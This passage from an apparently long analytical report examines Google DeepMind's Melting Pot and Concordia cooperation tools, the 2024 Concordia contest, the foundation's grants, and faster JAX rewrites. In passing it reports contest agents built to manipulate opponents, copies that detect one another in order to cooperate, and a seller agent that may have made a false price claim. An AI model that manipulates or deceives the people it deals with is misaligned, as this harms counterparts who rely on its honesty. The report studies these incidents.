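| Reality Show | Talk, then make choices in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | Persuasion, calculation, following conventions, discouraging antisocial behaviour |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders, while keeping their own villagers happy | Negotiation, persuasion |

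During the development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see how it scored in public scenarios. The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, which differed from the public ones in time, place, number of players and bots. Some bots cooperated with everyone, some were stubborn, and others cooperated only under certain conditions. The organisers also included a few groups of strangers who offered no real chance to cooperate, to see if agents could avoid being exploited.

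Each agent received a life story, with memories and a personality, that its designer hadn't seen, so a team had to write one agent that could play a fruit seller as well as a village elder. The organisers compared this to the "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing a society's rules without knowing one's own place in it. But the five substrates stayed the same in the hidden tests, so the contest showed how agents coped with new people and settings more than with new kinds of problem.

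The organisers had learned in 2023 that an agent could score well while the strangers it played with did badly. In the theoretical part of their paper, they proposed scoring an agent by the proportion of players who cooperate. In the contest, they scored each agent by its own returns and relied on choosing situations where selfish behaviour would not increase those returns.

This doesn't fully work for Haggling. In the example, Ada and Ben gain 3 coins between them at any price they agree on. If Ada is the tested agent, she scores twice as much at a price of 4 coins as at 3, but the extra coin comes from Ben. The score therefore rewards her for reaching a deal, which is cooperative, but also for taking a larger share of the gain. The organisers could have separated the two by reporting how much the bots gained, as they had recommended after the previous contest.

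Some teams again tried to recognise copies of their own agent. Secret AIgent built a "clone-detection mechanism" to encourage its copies to cooperate with each other, and Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found likely allies. They came 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the main ranking, so the idea worked much less well than it had in Melting Pot's Territory game. Another entrant described the contest as zero-sum, though the organisers had not, and wrote an agent to manipulate its opponents by repeating their statements in slightly altered form.

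### One language model for everyone

Every entry ran on the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The organisers compared it with models from the Llama and Mistral families and thought it offered the best performance for its cost. They also limited how many times an agent could call the model at each step.

The single-model rule kept richer teams from buying an advantage. Using a small model also made the thousands of conversations affordable for the organisers.

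Because of the rule, the contest couldn't show whether more capable models cooperate better or just get better at exploiting others. It also couldn't show whether a model's developer can train it to cooperate, because entrants could change only the code around the model. Agents built on different models also never interacted, although AI assistants from rival companies would have to deal with each other in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation might care more about all of these questions than about the best way to prompt Gemma 2.

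Even the results on scaffolding may not carry over to other models. For example, a component that reminds an agent every turn what it is trying to sell could help a small model that loses track of its goal but make no difference to a stronger one.

Teams tried many ideas within these limits. The winner, taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground between the other players while also considering its own expected profit. The runner-up described the situation and the other players, then asked the model to reason about the description as a "trusted advisor". The third-place agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Another entrant's published code, *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025), combined a summary of the past 24 hours, the ten most relevant memories, a record of who could be trusted, and a set of negotiation tactics.

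These designs are evidence that entrants can still be inventive when the model is fixed, though they all belong to the same type of research. The 2023 contest was open to both hand-written and trained agents, but in 2024 entrants could not work on the language model itself.

### Scores and weaknesses

Entrants made 878 submission attempts. Across the hidden scenarios, the average agent scored 0.426, on a scale where 0 is the worst result possible in theory and 1 is the best. This score can't be compared with the 2023 scores, for which 0 and 1 were the results of reference agents. Agents scored almost 0.9 in one scenario but well under 0.5 in most.

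Agents did worse when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. In the paper's summary, the organisers singled out persuasion and enforcing norms as particular weaknesses.

The evidence that agents are weak at specific abilities is weaker than it looks, because the ability labels overlap with the games. The persuasion label applies to every substrate except Haggling, a fruit-selling game, so a low persuasion score could mostly mean that agents found Haggling easier than the other games. The label for following conventions applies only to Reality Show, and the coordination label only to Pub Coordination. With 14 scenarios, a statistical model can't do much to separate an ability from the game it appears in.

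The organisers also estimated each entry's abilities, as they had for the Melting Pot contest. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in persuasion, and the worst were bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour. But the organisers had first discarded any label that wasn't associated with lower scores, so it is less surprising that the remaining labels seemed to measure difficulty. For some entries, the estimates predicted results less accurately than the entry's average score did.

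Transcripts give a better idea of what went wrong. In one Haggling game, an agent playing a merchant called Maeve said she had paid 2 coins for each apple, and on that basis offered to sell them for 1.5 coins each, then 1.25. If her claim was true, she was losing 0.75 coins on every apple. She may have invented the purchase price as a bargaining tactic, but if so it was a poor one, because it gave no reason for selling at a loss. The organisers' summary of the agents' behaviour, written by a language model, praised her adaptability and "pragmatic agreement".

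Entrants noticed similar problems. They often saw agents say one thing and then do another, and they struggled to make the model work out what other players wanted. The organisers found agents that got distracted or made selfish decisions, and often blamed the language model. In their paper's checklist, they admitted they could not gain "meaningful insights about cooperation in the contest agents". It is hard to tell whether an agent is cooperative when it forgets that it is supposed to make a profit.

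Several teams reported much higher scores in the development phase than in the final evaluation. The organisers suggested that teams had overfitted, adapting their agents too closely to the public scenarios. This is plausible, since teams had about two months of feedback on those scenarios. But the hidden scenarios contained less cooperative strangers and may just have been harder. Running untuned agents, such as the baselines, on both sets would test this by showing whether their scores fell too.

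All these results describe agents built on a small model from 2024. Far more capable models have appeared since, so 0.426 doesn't estimate how well current models cooperate. OpenSocialJax tested newer models in 2026, but on sharing apples, which is a different problem from bargaining over them. The contest's organisers published the entries' code, so other researchers could run the same agents on a current model. They would need to use the old version of Concordia, 1.8.9, or adapt the agents to version 2.

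### Fifteen good entries or five

The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 submissions did better than the best baseline, counting every entry that ranked higher. According to the contest's paper, only five had a lead too large to put down to chance over the "rational agent", a baseline that lists its options and picks the one that best serves its goal.

The ranking used Elo, a rating system from chess in which players gain points by beating others. The rational agent, which the organisers had given to the teams, came 16th with 1,477 points. The entry just above it had 1,480 points and the top entry had 1,588. On the usual Elo scale, they would win about 50.4% and 65% of comparisons with the rational agent, respectively. Most of the 25 teams thus did about as well as the rational agent or worse.

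The paper also refers to both a "top five" and a "top six". Five entries reached the final, and the organisers added the rational agent as a sixth participant. The finalists then played with each other instead of only with the organisers' bots:

| Agent | Elo in the evaluation | Elo in the final |
|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 1,564 (4th) | 1,561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 1,577 (2nd) | 1,538 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion | 1,562 (5th) | 1,533 |
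| super_agent | 1,566 (3rd) | 1,476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1,477 (16th) | 1,459 |
| Megamind | 1,588 (1st) | 1,433 |

The choice of unfamiliar agents in a contest like this has a large effect on who wins. Megamind ranked first when it played with the organisers' bots, but last, below the baseline, when it played with the other finalists' agents. Three other ranking methods put it fourth in the final, so its last place is partly a product of Elo, but none put it near the top. Megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, which may have suited simple bots better than other teams' agents.

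The rankings also depended on the scoring method. The organisers recalculated the first-stage rankings in four other ways, and the eventual winner's position ranged from joint second to 13th. Under two of those methods, it would have missed the final. The top three agents in the Elo ranking stayed in the top six under all the methods.

The final also created the incentive for spite that Oesterheld later warned about, because the organisers ranked finalists against the agents they played with. There is no sign that any finalist acted spitefully, and the teams couldn't know who would reach the final. Still, some teams disguised their agents' names to hide their methods, and others tried to guess their rivals' tactics from the names.

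### Entering while the code changed

Entrants had to build on software that its makers were still writing. Eight new versions of Concordia came out between the opening on 18 September 2024 and the final deadline on 19 November. The release notes collected by Ecosyste.ms show that some of the changes were substantial:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 October | A common memory component stops favouring recent or important memories; the developers warn that many agents may behave differently |
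| 19 October | State Formation, one of the five substrates, arrives |
| 13 November | The developers fix a bug that had hidden some outcomes from some players |
| 25 November | Improved baseline agents arrive, six days after the deadline |

The Cooperative AI Foundation had planned to end the development phase on 31 October, which would have given teams 12 days with State Formation. The paper gives the end date as 15 November, so the organisers seem to have allowed more time. Teams also complained of faulty tutorials, problems with the leaderboard, and changes to the "evaluation model" during the contest, which made their new scores hard to compare with old ones. The single-model rule was supposed to keep conditions equal, but it didn't help teams that had tuned their agents before the changes.

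Computing power was another difficulty. Despite the $33,000 of support, 14 of the 20 teams that answered a survey after the contest felt held back by limited resources. Some ran into Google Cloud's limits on graphics processors. Others couldn't reproduce the official evaluation on their own machines, so they depended on their one submission a day.

In the survey, teams that rated themselves highly at working with open-source code finished much higher. The correlation between this skill and final rank was −0.95, which is negative because 1st place is the lowest number. For general programming skill it was −0.81. Teams that claimed more knowledge of game theory or more experience with language models did slightly worse, if anything. A correlation of −0.95 is improbably strong for self-ratings from about 20 teams, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But if the pattern is real, the contest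 favoured people who could keep up with Google DeepMind's changing code over people who knew a lot about cooperation.

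## Whether outside researchers changed what they studied

Contest entrants used Google DeepMind's tools for a few months to compete for prizes. If the tools had a wider influence, they should also appear in research that academics planned themselves. Some users of Melting Pot and Concordia are fairly easy to find, but finding out what they would have studied without the tools is much harder.

### The foundation's grants

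The Cooperative AI Foundation describes 12 grants in its main list, last updated in December 2024, and described five more in July 2025 (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025). The 17 grants come to $3.09 million, £250,714, €172,000 and 1.01 million Swedish kronor, or roughly $3.7 million. Two of the grant summaries mention Melting Pot, and none mentions Concordia. Those two grants total about $147,000, or 4% of the money.

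Even that figure overstates how many grantees chose the tool. One of the two grants went to an organiser of the 2023 contest to pay for the contest. The other gave £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London to study opponent shaping, in which an agent tries to influence how its opponents learn. The summary of that grant mentions Melting Pot only because of related but independent work that let some scenarios run with fewer resources. None of the 17 summaries describes an outside academic choosing either tool for their own project.

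Each summary is only a paragraph long, though, and may leave out software the researchers used. Projects on multi-agent learning at Oxford, Bonn and Harvard could have used Melting Pot without the summary mentioning it. The foundation also said in July 2025 that it had not yet published four of that year's grants.

The proportion is less informative because some grantees didn't need a test environment, such as the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that works on game and decision theory, or the Stockholm institute that is studying international security risks for diplomats. Seven of the 17 projects began in 2023 or earlier, so their researchers had probably made their plans before Google DeepMind released Concordia in December 2023.

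The published list reflects the Cooperative AI Foundation's preferences as well as the researchers'. In its 2024 accounts, the foundation reported a little more than 350 applications that year, of which it funded three, for £657,000. The applications would be much better evidence of what academics wanted to study. If the foundation rejected many proposals for work on Melting Pot or Concordia, the list would understate the tools' popularity.

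### What grantees built or used instead

Several grantees needed a way to test cooperation and either built one or chose one from somewhere else:

| Project | Institution | Grant | Test or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and negotiation in language models | Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | A new benchmark of conversations with people |
| Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms | Michigan | $347,424 | New measures of cooperation |
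| Emergent norms for sustainable cooperation | Washington | $293,574 | New environments, including GovSim |
| Adapting to new teams | New York University | $150,974 | Welfare Diplomacy |

The foundation gave $743,574 to the two projects that planned new environments, more than five times what it gave for the Melting Pot contest. This suggests that it was not trying to establish Google DeepMind's tools as the standard.

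GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, gives language models a shared resource that they can use up if they take too much. Players face the same problem in Melting Pot's Commons Harvest. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, game theorists' work on public goods and common resources inspired the project. That work is much older than both Google DeepMind tools, so Max Kleiman-Weiner, who leads the project, could have chosen this subject without them.

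Eugene Vinitsky's project at New York University concerns agents that adapt to unfamiliar partners, which is also Melting Pot's central subject. The agent has to learn its new partners' habits from a few interactions with them. Melting Pot's official tests don't allow this. Vinitsky plans to use Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy, to test whether the agent can form stable alliances that benefit their members without being exploited by its partners.

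In the Michigan project, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman want to measure the success of both reinforcement-learning agents and language-model agents by the outcomes they produce. Their measures should account for how much an agent cares about others' welfare and how competently and creatively it promotes that welfare. The Melting Pot contest would have benefited from such a measure, since its score left out what happened to the bots.

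These grants show that academics had other options and that the charity was willing to pay for them, but Google DeepMind may still have influenced what the researchers chose to study. Its contests featured negotiation, norms and unfamiliar partners, and researchers could have taken up those ideas without using its software.

Younger researchers the charity supports are also building their own tests. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 people chosen from 240 applicants. None of their profiles names Melting Pot or Concordia. One fellow plans a testbed in which groups of agents do research and development, with decoy agents that try to draw the others into collusion. The foundation has also published a blog post on CoopEval, which it describes as a framework for comparing cooperation mechanisms.

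### Outside the grants: Melting Pot as a yardstick

Some Melting Pot users appear to have little interest in the contests' subject. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents MATWM, a method that gives agents a learned model of the environment so that they can learn from less experience. The researchers needed games that agents see as images, because earlier multi-agent methods of this kind couldn't handle them.

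The researchers tested MATWM on games from Melting Pot and PettingZoo, another free collection. In PettingZoo's cooperative version of Pong, MATWM had a median score of 54.5 after 50,000 steps, while the best of four rival methods had 11.7. Both collections served the same purpose in this research, and the social dilemmas were useful mainly because they supplied images as input.

*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) deals with a different problem in training. When several agents learn at once, each may adjust to the others in a way that undoes what they have just learned, so their strategies chase each other in circles. The method tries to separate this circular movement from the part of each learning step that makes steady progress. Its developers compared it with existing methods on three Melting Pot scenarios, each with five training runs:

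| Method | Choosing a convention | Cooking together | Clean Up | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, best version | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| MAPPO | 86.3 | 96.9 | 86.2 | 89.8 |
| IPPO | 100.0 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 71.7 |
| COMA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores are percentages on a normalised scale. Since one method gets exactly 0 everywhere and another exactly 100, the scale probably runs from the worst method in the comparison to the best. If so, the new method's score of 100 in Clean Up shows that it did better than the other methods there, but not that the agents solved the dilemma.

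*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) took its question from video games. The researchers wanted one trained program to play many characters with different personalities. They tested their method first with four agents on a small grid, then on Melting Pot, and finally with 64 agents in a commercial game engine. They used Melting Pot to see whether the method would still work, without changing it, when the pictures, actions and social dilemmas were different. One of their measures was whether an agent's behaviour revealed its personality.

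*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which studies how agents adapt to others, comes closest to Melting Pot's own purpose. The researchers chose six games, including Clean Up, Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, and held one out for testing. Their test is harder in one respect than Melting Pot's official test, because the agents face a new game as well as new partners.

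In all four papers, the researchers seem to have used Melting Pot to study a machine-learning problem they already had in mind. Even the problem of adapting to others is older than the software. In *Beyond the high score*, by contrast, Tešić and colleagues set out to discover what the contest's scores had measured. That question would not have existed without Melting Pot, but some of the researchers had helped organise the contest, so the paper provides little evidence about whether Melting Pot changed what outsiders studied.

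Sceptics predicted that users would cluster around dilemmas that the designers had already programmed, and some evidence supports them. Three of these four papers use Clean Up, as do *OpenSocialJax* and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, although the suite has about 50 games. These few papers are not a fair sample of all Melting Pot research, but researchers would have good reason to keep choosing a game that reviewers recognise and earlier papers have used.

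The prediction that users would adopt the official score has been less accurate. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* uses measures of personality, and the transformer paper averages the rewards of all the agents. *OpenSocialJax* reports how evenly the players share what they earn. Researchers who weren't competing for a prize evidently felt free to choose their own measures of success.

### Concordia as a social laboratory

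The Concordia papers are more often about people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) simulates experiments on how people enforce social norms. The researchers first refined their agents by trying to reproduce known human behaviour, then used them to predict what would happen in new situations. The order matters because there is little reason to trust the predictions of a simulation that can't reproduce a known result.

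The researchers varied which Concordia components contributed to an agent's choice of action, to find out which kinds of thinking the agent needed. One component gave the agent a personality, and another prompted it to consider what kind of person its partner was and how that person might respond. In a second study, the researchers added a component for strategic thinking to some agents and one for emotions to others. If an agent punishes cheats only when it has the partner component, for instance, thinking about the partner probably matters in the simulation.

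The subject came from social psychology, but Concordia made one version of the question particularly convenient to study, because researchers can easily add a component, rerun the simulation and compare the results. A researcher with a different tool might have asked how the strength of a punishment affects cooperation, or trained agents to discover norms themselves. Sceptics have this sort of influence in mind, although changing one part at a time is also good experimental practice.

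*Doing Things with Words* (2025) uses Concordia to study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe or want. The experiment needed more structure than open conversation provides, so the researchers limited agents to multiple-choice actions, although Concordia lets agents do anything they can describe. They also included a component that worked out whether and how an action affected other agents.

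*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) recreates the conditions of a laboratory experiment in simulation. Each scene has a fixed place, set events and a limited cast. Participants describe their intentions freely, but the game master keeps them within the procedure. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, the family of models used in the 2024 contest. The paper's subject had little to do with that contest, since psychologists could ask the same questions about attitudes without knowing of any cooperation benchmark.

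These subjects suit Concordia well. In their 2025 technical report, Vezhnevets and colleagues gave negotiating social norms and spreading gossip about people's identities as examples of what the library could model. They also distinguished predicting an election, where only the right answer matters, from simulating one, where the program's mechanisms should resemble those in the real world so that researchers can learn from changing one of them. The paper on norm enforcement came out in the same month, so its subject can't have come from the report. Researchers may already have had such questions and looked for software that could handle them.

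Staff at the United Nations University have made this easier with the Concordia Simulation Builder. The web interface has 38 ready-made templates and works with eight language model providers. The templates cover the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, cybersecurity, policy analysis and game theory, and some are adapted from Google DeepMind's examples. Users can run the same simulation many times with different settings, then export the results for analysis in Excel or a statistics package.

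The builder lets more people use Google DeepMind's library, but much of its subject matter comes from the United Nations. An official who wants to simulate a water shortage can start from a UN template and may never learn what the 2024 contest rewarded. Because beginners usually start from an example, template writers now have some of the influence that sceptics attribute to the library's makers. The university invites users to contribute their own templates.

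### Contestants and students

The contests' organisers hoped to bring people into the field, so the best evidence would be what entrants did next. Team rookie's paper is about its Melting Pot entry, and one Concordia entrant's published code is likewise a record of the contest. Neither shows that anybody took up a new subject afterwards. The Cooperative AI Foundation called community-building the primary goal of the Concordia contest, but its accounts give only the numbers of participants, submissions and entries above the best baseline. These figures don't show whether entrants went on to study cooperation after the contest.

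The charity has better evidence about its other events. Its 2024 summer school had 46 attendees, most of them at or near the start of a PhD, and 74% reported that it had increased their motivation to work on cooperative AI. Senior researchers went to a separate retreat that year, and a clear majority said it had helped them clarify their research priorities. Participants were reporting to the organisation that had hosted them, and motivation often fades, but their answers concern their plans, which a count of submissions doesn't measure. The answers also suggest that the charity may influence researchers more through meetings than through software.

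Some students who come to these events are still interested in Melting Pot. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Claude Formanek won best poster with "Molten Pot: Evaluations & Datasets for Social Offline Reinforcement Learning". In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from recordings of past behaviour instead of trying actions itself. The title suggests that Formanek is adapting Melting Pot to this kind of research, five years after its release. Posters that received honourable mentions covered verifiable promises, the reputations of language models, and agents that people might need to switch off.

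### The move to language models

Google DeepMind's main tool for this research used trained agents in 2021 and language-model agents in 2023. Much of AI research was also moving to language models, especially after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A student who switched from Melting Pot to Concordia in 2024 might have been following the laboratory, or might equally have been following the wider field.

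The charity's grants shifted toward language models more slowly. Summaries mention language models for one of the seven projects that began by 2023 and three of the ten that began later. Those three also involve reinforcement learning. In two guidance pages for applicants, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* and *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts work with either language models or reinforcement learning, as long as applicants explain why their results should apply to more advanced agents. The second page recommends existing benchmarks when they measure the right thing precisely enough, but doesn't name Melting Pot or Concordia.

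Outside researchers didn't all follow Google DeepMind in moving to language models either. The four Melting Pot papers above date from 2025 and 2026, well after Concordia's release, and all of them train agents by reinforcement learning. *OpenSocialJax* moved partway toward language by putting language models into new versions of the older games. Academics kept using Melting Pot after its makers turned to Concordia, which suggests they weren't simply copying the laboratory. Melting Pot may have had a lasting effect on their work because it had become a convenient place to test new training methods.

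By 2026, the two organisations wanted something different from both tools. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the call for a research fund that the two organisations launched with other partners, asks for testbeds in which many agents built on the most advanced models interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memories and economic limits. According to the call, stylised games and simulated societies had been useful but had important limitations.

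Applicants could not propose "toy systems", which included simple repeated games unless the results could credibly be extended to realistic language agents. A new algorithm for Clean Up or a rerun of the 2024 contest on its small model would almost certainly have been out of scope. The fund also excluded work that makes individual agents more cooperative but tests them only alone or in pairs, and work that mainly improves cooperative abilities without a clear safety purpose. The two contests had aimed to improve such abilities.

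The call names neither Melting Pot nor Concordia. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) says that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone" and invites others to build the new testbeds, which suggests that the company was not determined to keep academics on its own software. But offering up to $10 million for research on listed topics is a more direct way to influence a field than giving away software. One of the three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, another from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the third from ARIA, a British government research agency.

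### What would have happened anyway

DeepMind's researchers had published on social dilemmas among learning agents since 2017, four years before Melting Pot, and Clean Up first appeared in 2018. Academics could have taken up the subject after reading those papers. Anyone comparing research before and after July 2021 would miss any earlier influence and could credit Melting Pot with changes that were already under way.

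A better method would compare researchers who adopted the tool with similar researchers who didn't. Suppose someone measured the share of each group's papers that dealt with mixed-motive settings:

| Invented example | Before Melting Pot | After Melting Pot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research groups that adopted it | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Similar groups that did not | 15% | 40% | +25 points |

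The figure rose by 30 points among adopters (from 20 to 50) and by 25 points among the other groups (from 15 to 40), so the tool's estimated effect is 5 points rather than 30. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool. One way to check this is to see whether they were moving in parallel for several years beforehand.

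A professor could easily have decided to study social dilemmas before looking for a suitable test and finding Melting Pot, so adopting the software doesn't show that it changed what the professor studied. Researchers could check whether the question or the software came first by looking at grant proposals and thesis plans written before people started using the tool. The effect could also be underestimated, because groups that never installed the software may have read papers by those that did.

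For Concordia, the comparison would have to include researchers who moved to language models without it, such as the GovSim team. If Concordia's users moved at about the same time and studied much the same things, general enthusiasm for language models would be the simpler explanation. If they took up the contest's five situations and kept studying them while other researchers studied different problems, that would suggest Concordia had influenced their choices.

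Distinctive features of the software could also help to trace its influence, such as a game master that decides the results of agents' actions, or a score that leaves out the bots' rewards. If such features spread to software and papers with no other connection to Google DeepMind, the ideas probably came from its tools. An interest in language models is less distinctive, because researchers could develop it without the company. Bargaining over prices or sharing a fishery would also be much weaker evidence, because economists studied both long before the software existed.

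The Cooperative AI Foundation is well placed to collect some of these data. It could count how many of its 350 grant applications from 2024, including those it rejected, proposed to use each tool. It could also ask the 197 Concordia contestants what they were working on before the contest and what they work on now. The 2026 fund, whose recipients the foundation and its partners planned to choose that autumn, will provide another test. Applicants could extend Concordia, adapt a rival or start again, and the call favoured none of these options by name, so the proposals should show which they preferred.

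## Whether users can change, replace or leave the tools

Google DeepMind's choices matter less to researchers who can change the tools or do without them. The licence allows both, but whether a research group can do either in practice depends mostly on the cost of training agents and on who maintains the software.

### What the licence gives users

Melting Pot and Concordia both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Cloudsmith, a company that distributes software packages, summarises the licence's terms in its *gdm-concordia* listing. Users may change the code, pass it on, keep their changes private or release them under other terms, and use the patents that cover it. They must credit the source, and they get no right to the trademarks. A university could therefore publish a version of Melting Pot whose score counts the bots' rewards, and a company could sell one, without asking permission, as long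 as they didn't present it as Google DeepMind's. Staff at the United Nations University released their web interface for Concordia under the same licence.

The licence does not entitle users to support from Google DeepMind. Leibo and colleagues wrote on Melting Pot's project page that they planned to maintain and extend the suite, but the page also has a disclaimer that the suite is "not an officially supported Google product". Concordia has the same disclaimer.

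Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SocialJax* that DeepMind hadn't published its code for the reference agents, so other researchers can compare their results with those agents' scores but can't rerun the training. In August 2022 the developers moved their trained models from the code repository to Google's cloud storage, according to Google DeepMind's release notes. Anyone who wants a fully independent copy of the test therefore has to save the models as well as the code.

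Users can propose changes to the official version, but Google DeepMind's staff decide whether to accept them. Users waited almost six months for official corrections to the two faulty scenarios from the 2023 contest, one with the wrong bot and one a duplicate. Google DeepMind listed both faults in its release notes when it added the contest's scenarios to the suite in June 2024, but released the corrections in December. Any user could have fixed their own copy in the meantime, but their results would then have differed from those of everyone who used the official one.

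### The cost of a billion steps

The main practical barrier to using Melting Pot is the computing time needed to train agents, which need an enormous amount of play to learn anything. Guo and colleagues compared training times on a machine with 14 processor cores and one Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training for a billion steps, the amount DeepMind gave its own reference agents in every game, took about 150 hours with the training software used in one of Melting Pot's two example programs and about 1,300 hours, nearly eight weeks, with the software used in the other.

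Researchers also have to repeat each experiment, since learning agents can turn out differently by chance. Five runs at 150 hours each would occupy the machine for a month. DeepMind could spread such work over many machines. Guo and colleagues say Melting Pot needs more than 1,000 processors, unless researchers are willing to wait.

Running the game takes some of this time. Guo and colleagues got 2,700 steps per second from one copy of Clean Up, far fewer than Melting Pot's engine can run in a simple two-player game. At that speed, a billion steps would take more than four days even if the agents needed no time to choose their actions or learn from them.

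### Running the game and the learning on one chip

The game normally runs on a computer's main processor, while the agents' neural networks run on a graphics processor. At each step, the main processor computes what every agent sees and sends this to the graphics processor, which computes the agents' actions and sends them back, so each processor spends part of its time waiting for the other.

Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) moved a range of multi-agent games onto the graphics processor in *JaxMARL*, and gave three reasons why this is faster. The computer no longer has to copy data between the main processor and the graphics processor. The graphics processor can run thousands of copies of a game side by side, because it is good at doing the same calculation on many sets of numbers. The software can also translate the whole program into efficient instructions for the graphics processor.

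A game benefits only if somebody rewrites it in a suitable form. Rutherford et al. and Guo et al. both used JAX, a free programming library from Google. Researchers who leave Melting Pot for these rewrites still depend on Google software, but JAX is a general tool that isn't built around any particular idea of cooperation.

SocialJax contains nine games, mostly derived from Melting Pot 2.0. Guo and colleagues measured how many steps per second some of them could run when agents acted at random:

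| Game | Original, one copy | SocialJax, one copy | SocialJax, 4,096 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12,000 | 2,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Clean Up | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 4,500 | 2,200 | 2,700,000 |

A single copy runs more slowly in the rewrite than in the original, so the gain comes from running many copies at once. The last column makes the gain look larger than it is, because a machine can also run several copies of the original. If each of the 14 cores ran one copy of Clean Up at full speed, they would run about 38,000 steps per second in total, and SocialJax would be about 16 times as fast rather than 226 times.

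The gain is larger when training is included. Guo and colleagues found that training with SocialJax was 50 to 140 times faster in Clean Up and 50 to 400 times faster in Coins, where a billion steps took less than three hours. Five runs of Coins would take less than a day instead of a month. But the comparison was with the kind of training software in Melting Pot's examples, and Melting Pot's makers say they never used their main example program in their own work. A well-tuned system for the original games might narrow the gap.

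JaxMARL's headline figures are much higher, but they come from other games. In a simple game with moving particles, Rutherford and colleagues trained agents about 14 times faster than with existing software, or up to 12,500 times faster per run when they did many runs at once. With another training method, they finished 1,024 runs in 198 seconds, while the older software needed 70 minutes for one. They also reported that their replacement for the StarCraft challenge trained agents 40,000 times faster on a single Nvidia 2080, a gaming graphics card, again with many runs at once. A student who needs one trained agent would get a speed-up closer to 14 times.

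### The charity's part in the rewrites

In its summary of a £10,000 grant to Akbir Khan, the Cooperative AI Foundation mentions but doesn't name a version of Melting Pot's scenarios that takes less computing power to run. This is probably STORM, a set of games in JaxMARL that Rutherford and colleagues modelled on Melting Pot's "in the Matrix" games, such as the prisoner's dilemma game from the 2023 contest. Khan co-authored JaxMARL. The foundation calls this version independent of the grant, so the £10,000 should not be counted as paying for it.

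A larger grant may have helped more. The foundation gave £166,370 to help establish Jakob Foerster's laboratory at Oxford and to add Christian Schroeder de Witt as its first postdoctoral researcher. Both co-wrote JaxMARL, so the foundation supported some of the people who made it easier to do without Google DeepMind's version, whether or not it intended to.

Khan's own research shows why games that take little compute matter. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to influence how its partner learns. The partner updates its behaviour after every episode, but the agent updates only after a series of episodes, so training takes many episodes. They also averaged their results over 100 random starting points. In a version of Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma game, their agent and its partner earned about 22 points each per episode,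 while two ordinary learning agents earned fewer than 6 each.

Khan and colleagues also found that an older test, the Coin Game, was too easy to beat with simple strategies. Rutherford and colleagues, academics dissatisfied with the available tests, built a new one called STORM. They designed it to avoid the Coin Game's problems and added randomness that Melting Pot's versions of the games lacked.

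### What the rewrites leave out

Neither rewrite includes Melting Pot's trained bots, which were central to Leibo and colleagues' method. Without them, researchers can find out whether agents learn to cooperate with each other, but not how those agents would rank on Melting Pot's test with unfamiliar agents.

Melting Pot's bots would be difficult to move to SocialJax. SocialJax agents see a grid of numbers instead of an image, and the layouts differ from the originals, so the bots would probably need retraining. Faster games would reduce the computing time this takes, but someone would still have to decide how each bot should behave and check that it had learned to do so.

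Guo and colleagues did something similar on a small scale. They trained one set of agents on a shared reward and another on individual rewards, then mixed them in different proportions to see when selfish behaviour earned more reward. In Clean Up, apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated, and once three did, any other agent gained by leaving the cleaning to them. These mixtures test the games more than the agents, and two types of partner are a poor substitute for bots that retaliate or wait for others to start cleaning.

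The rewrites also offer much less variety. STORM covers games with a fixed table of payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma. SocialJax has nine games, while Melting Pot has about 50. Losing the pixels matters less, because the organisers of the 2023 contest found that most of the visual detail made little difference.

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues gave researchers another measure of success for each game, such as the number of river squares that agents clean in Clean Up. They also varied how much agents valued each other's rewards. In Clean Up, agents that valued only their own rewards earned nothing, those that valued others' rewards half as much as their own earned 1,780 points on average, and those that valued them equally earned 970. Guo and colleagues thought that when agents value everyone's rewards equally, an agent has trouble telling which of its own actions helped and can benefit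 from others' work without contributing.

This question was about how to train cooperative agents and didn't involve the focal per-capita return. Leibo, of Google DeepMind, co-wrote SocialJax with four researchers at King's College London and one at Eindhoven University of Technology. A British public research council supported the project. Leibo's involvement suggests that at least one of Melting Pot's makers was happy for academics to adapt it.

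### Who keeps the tools working

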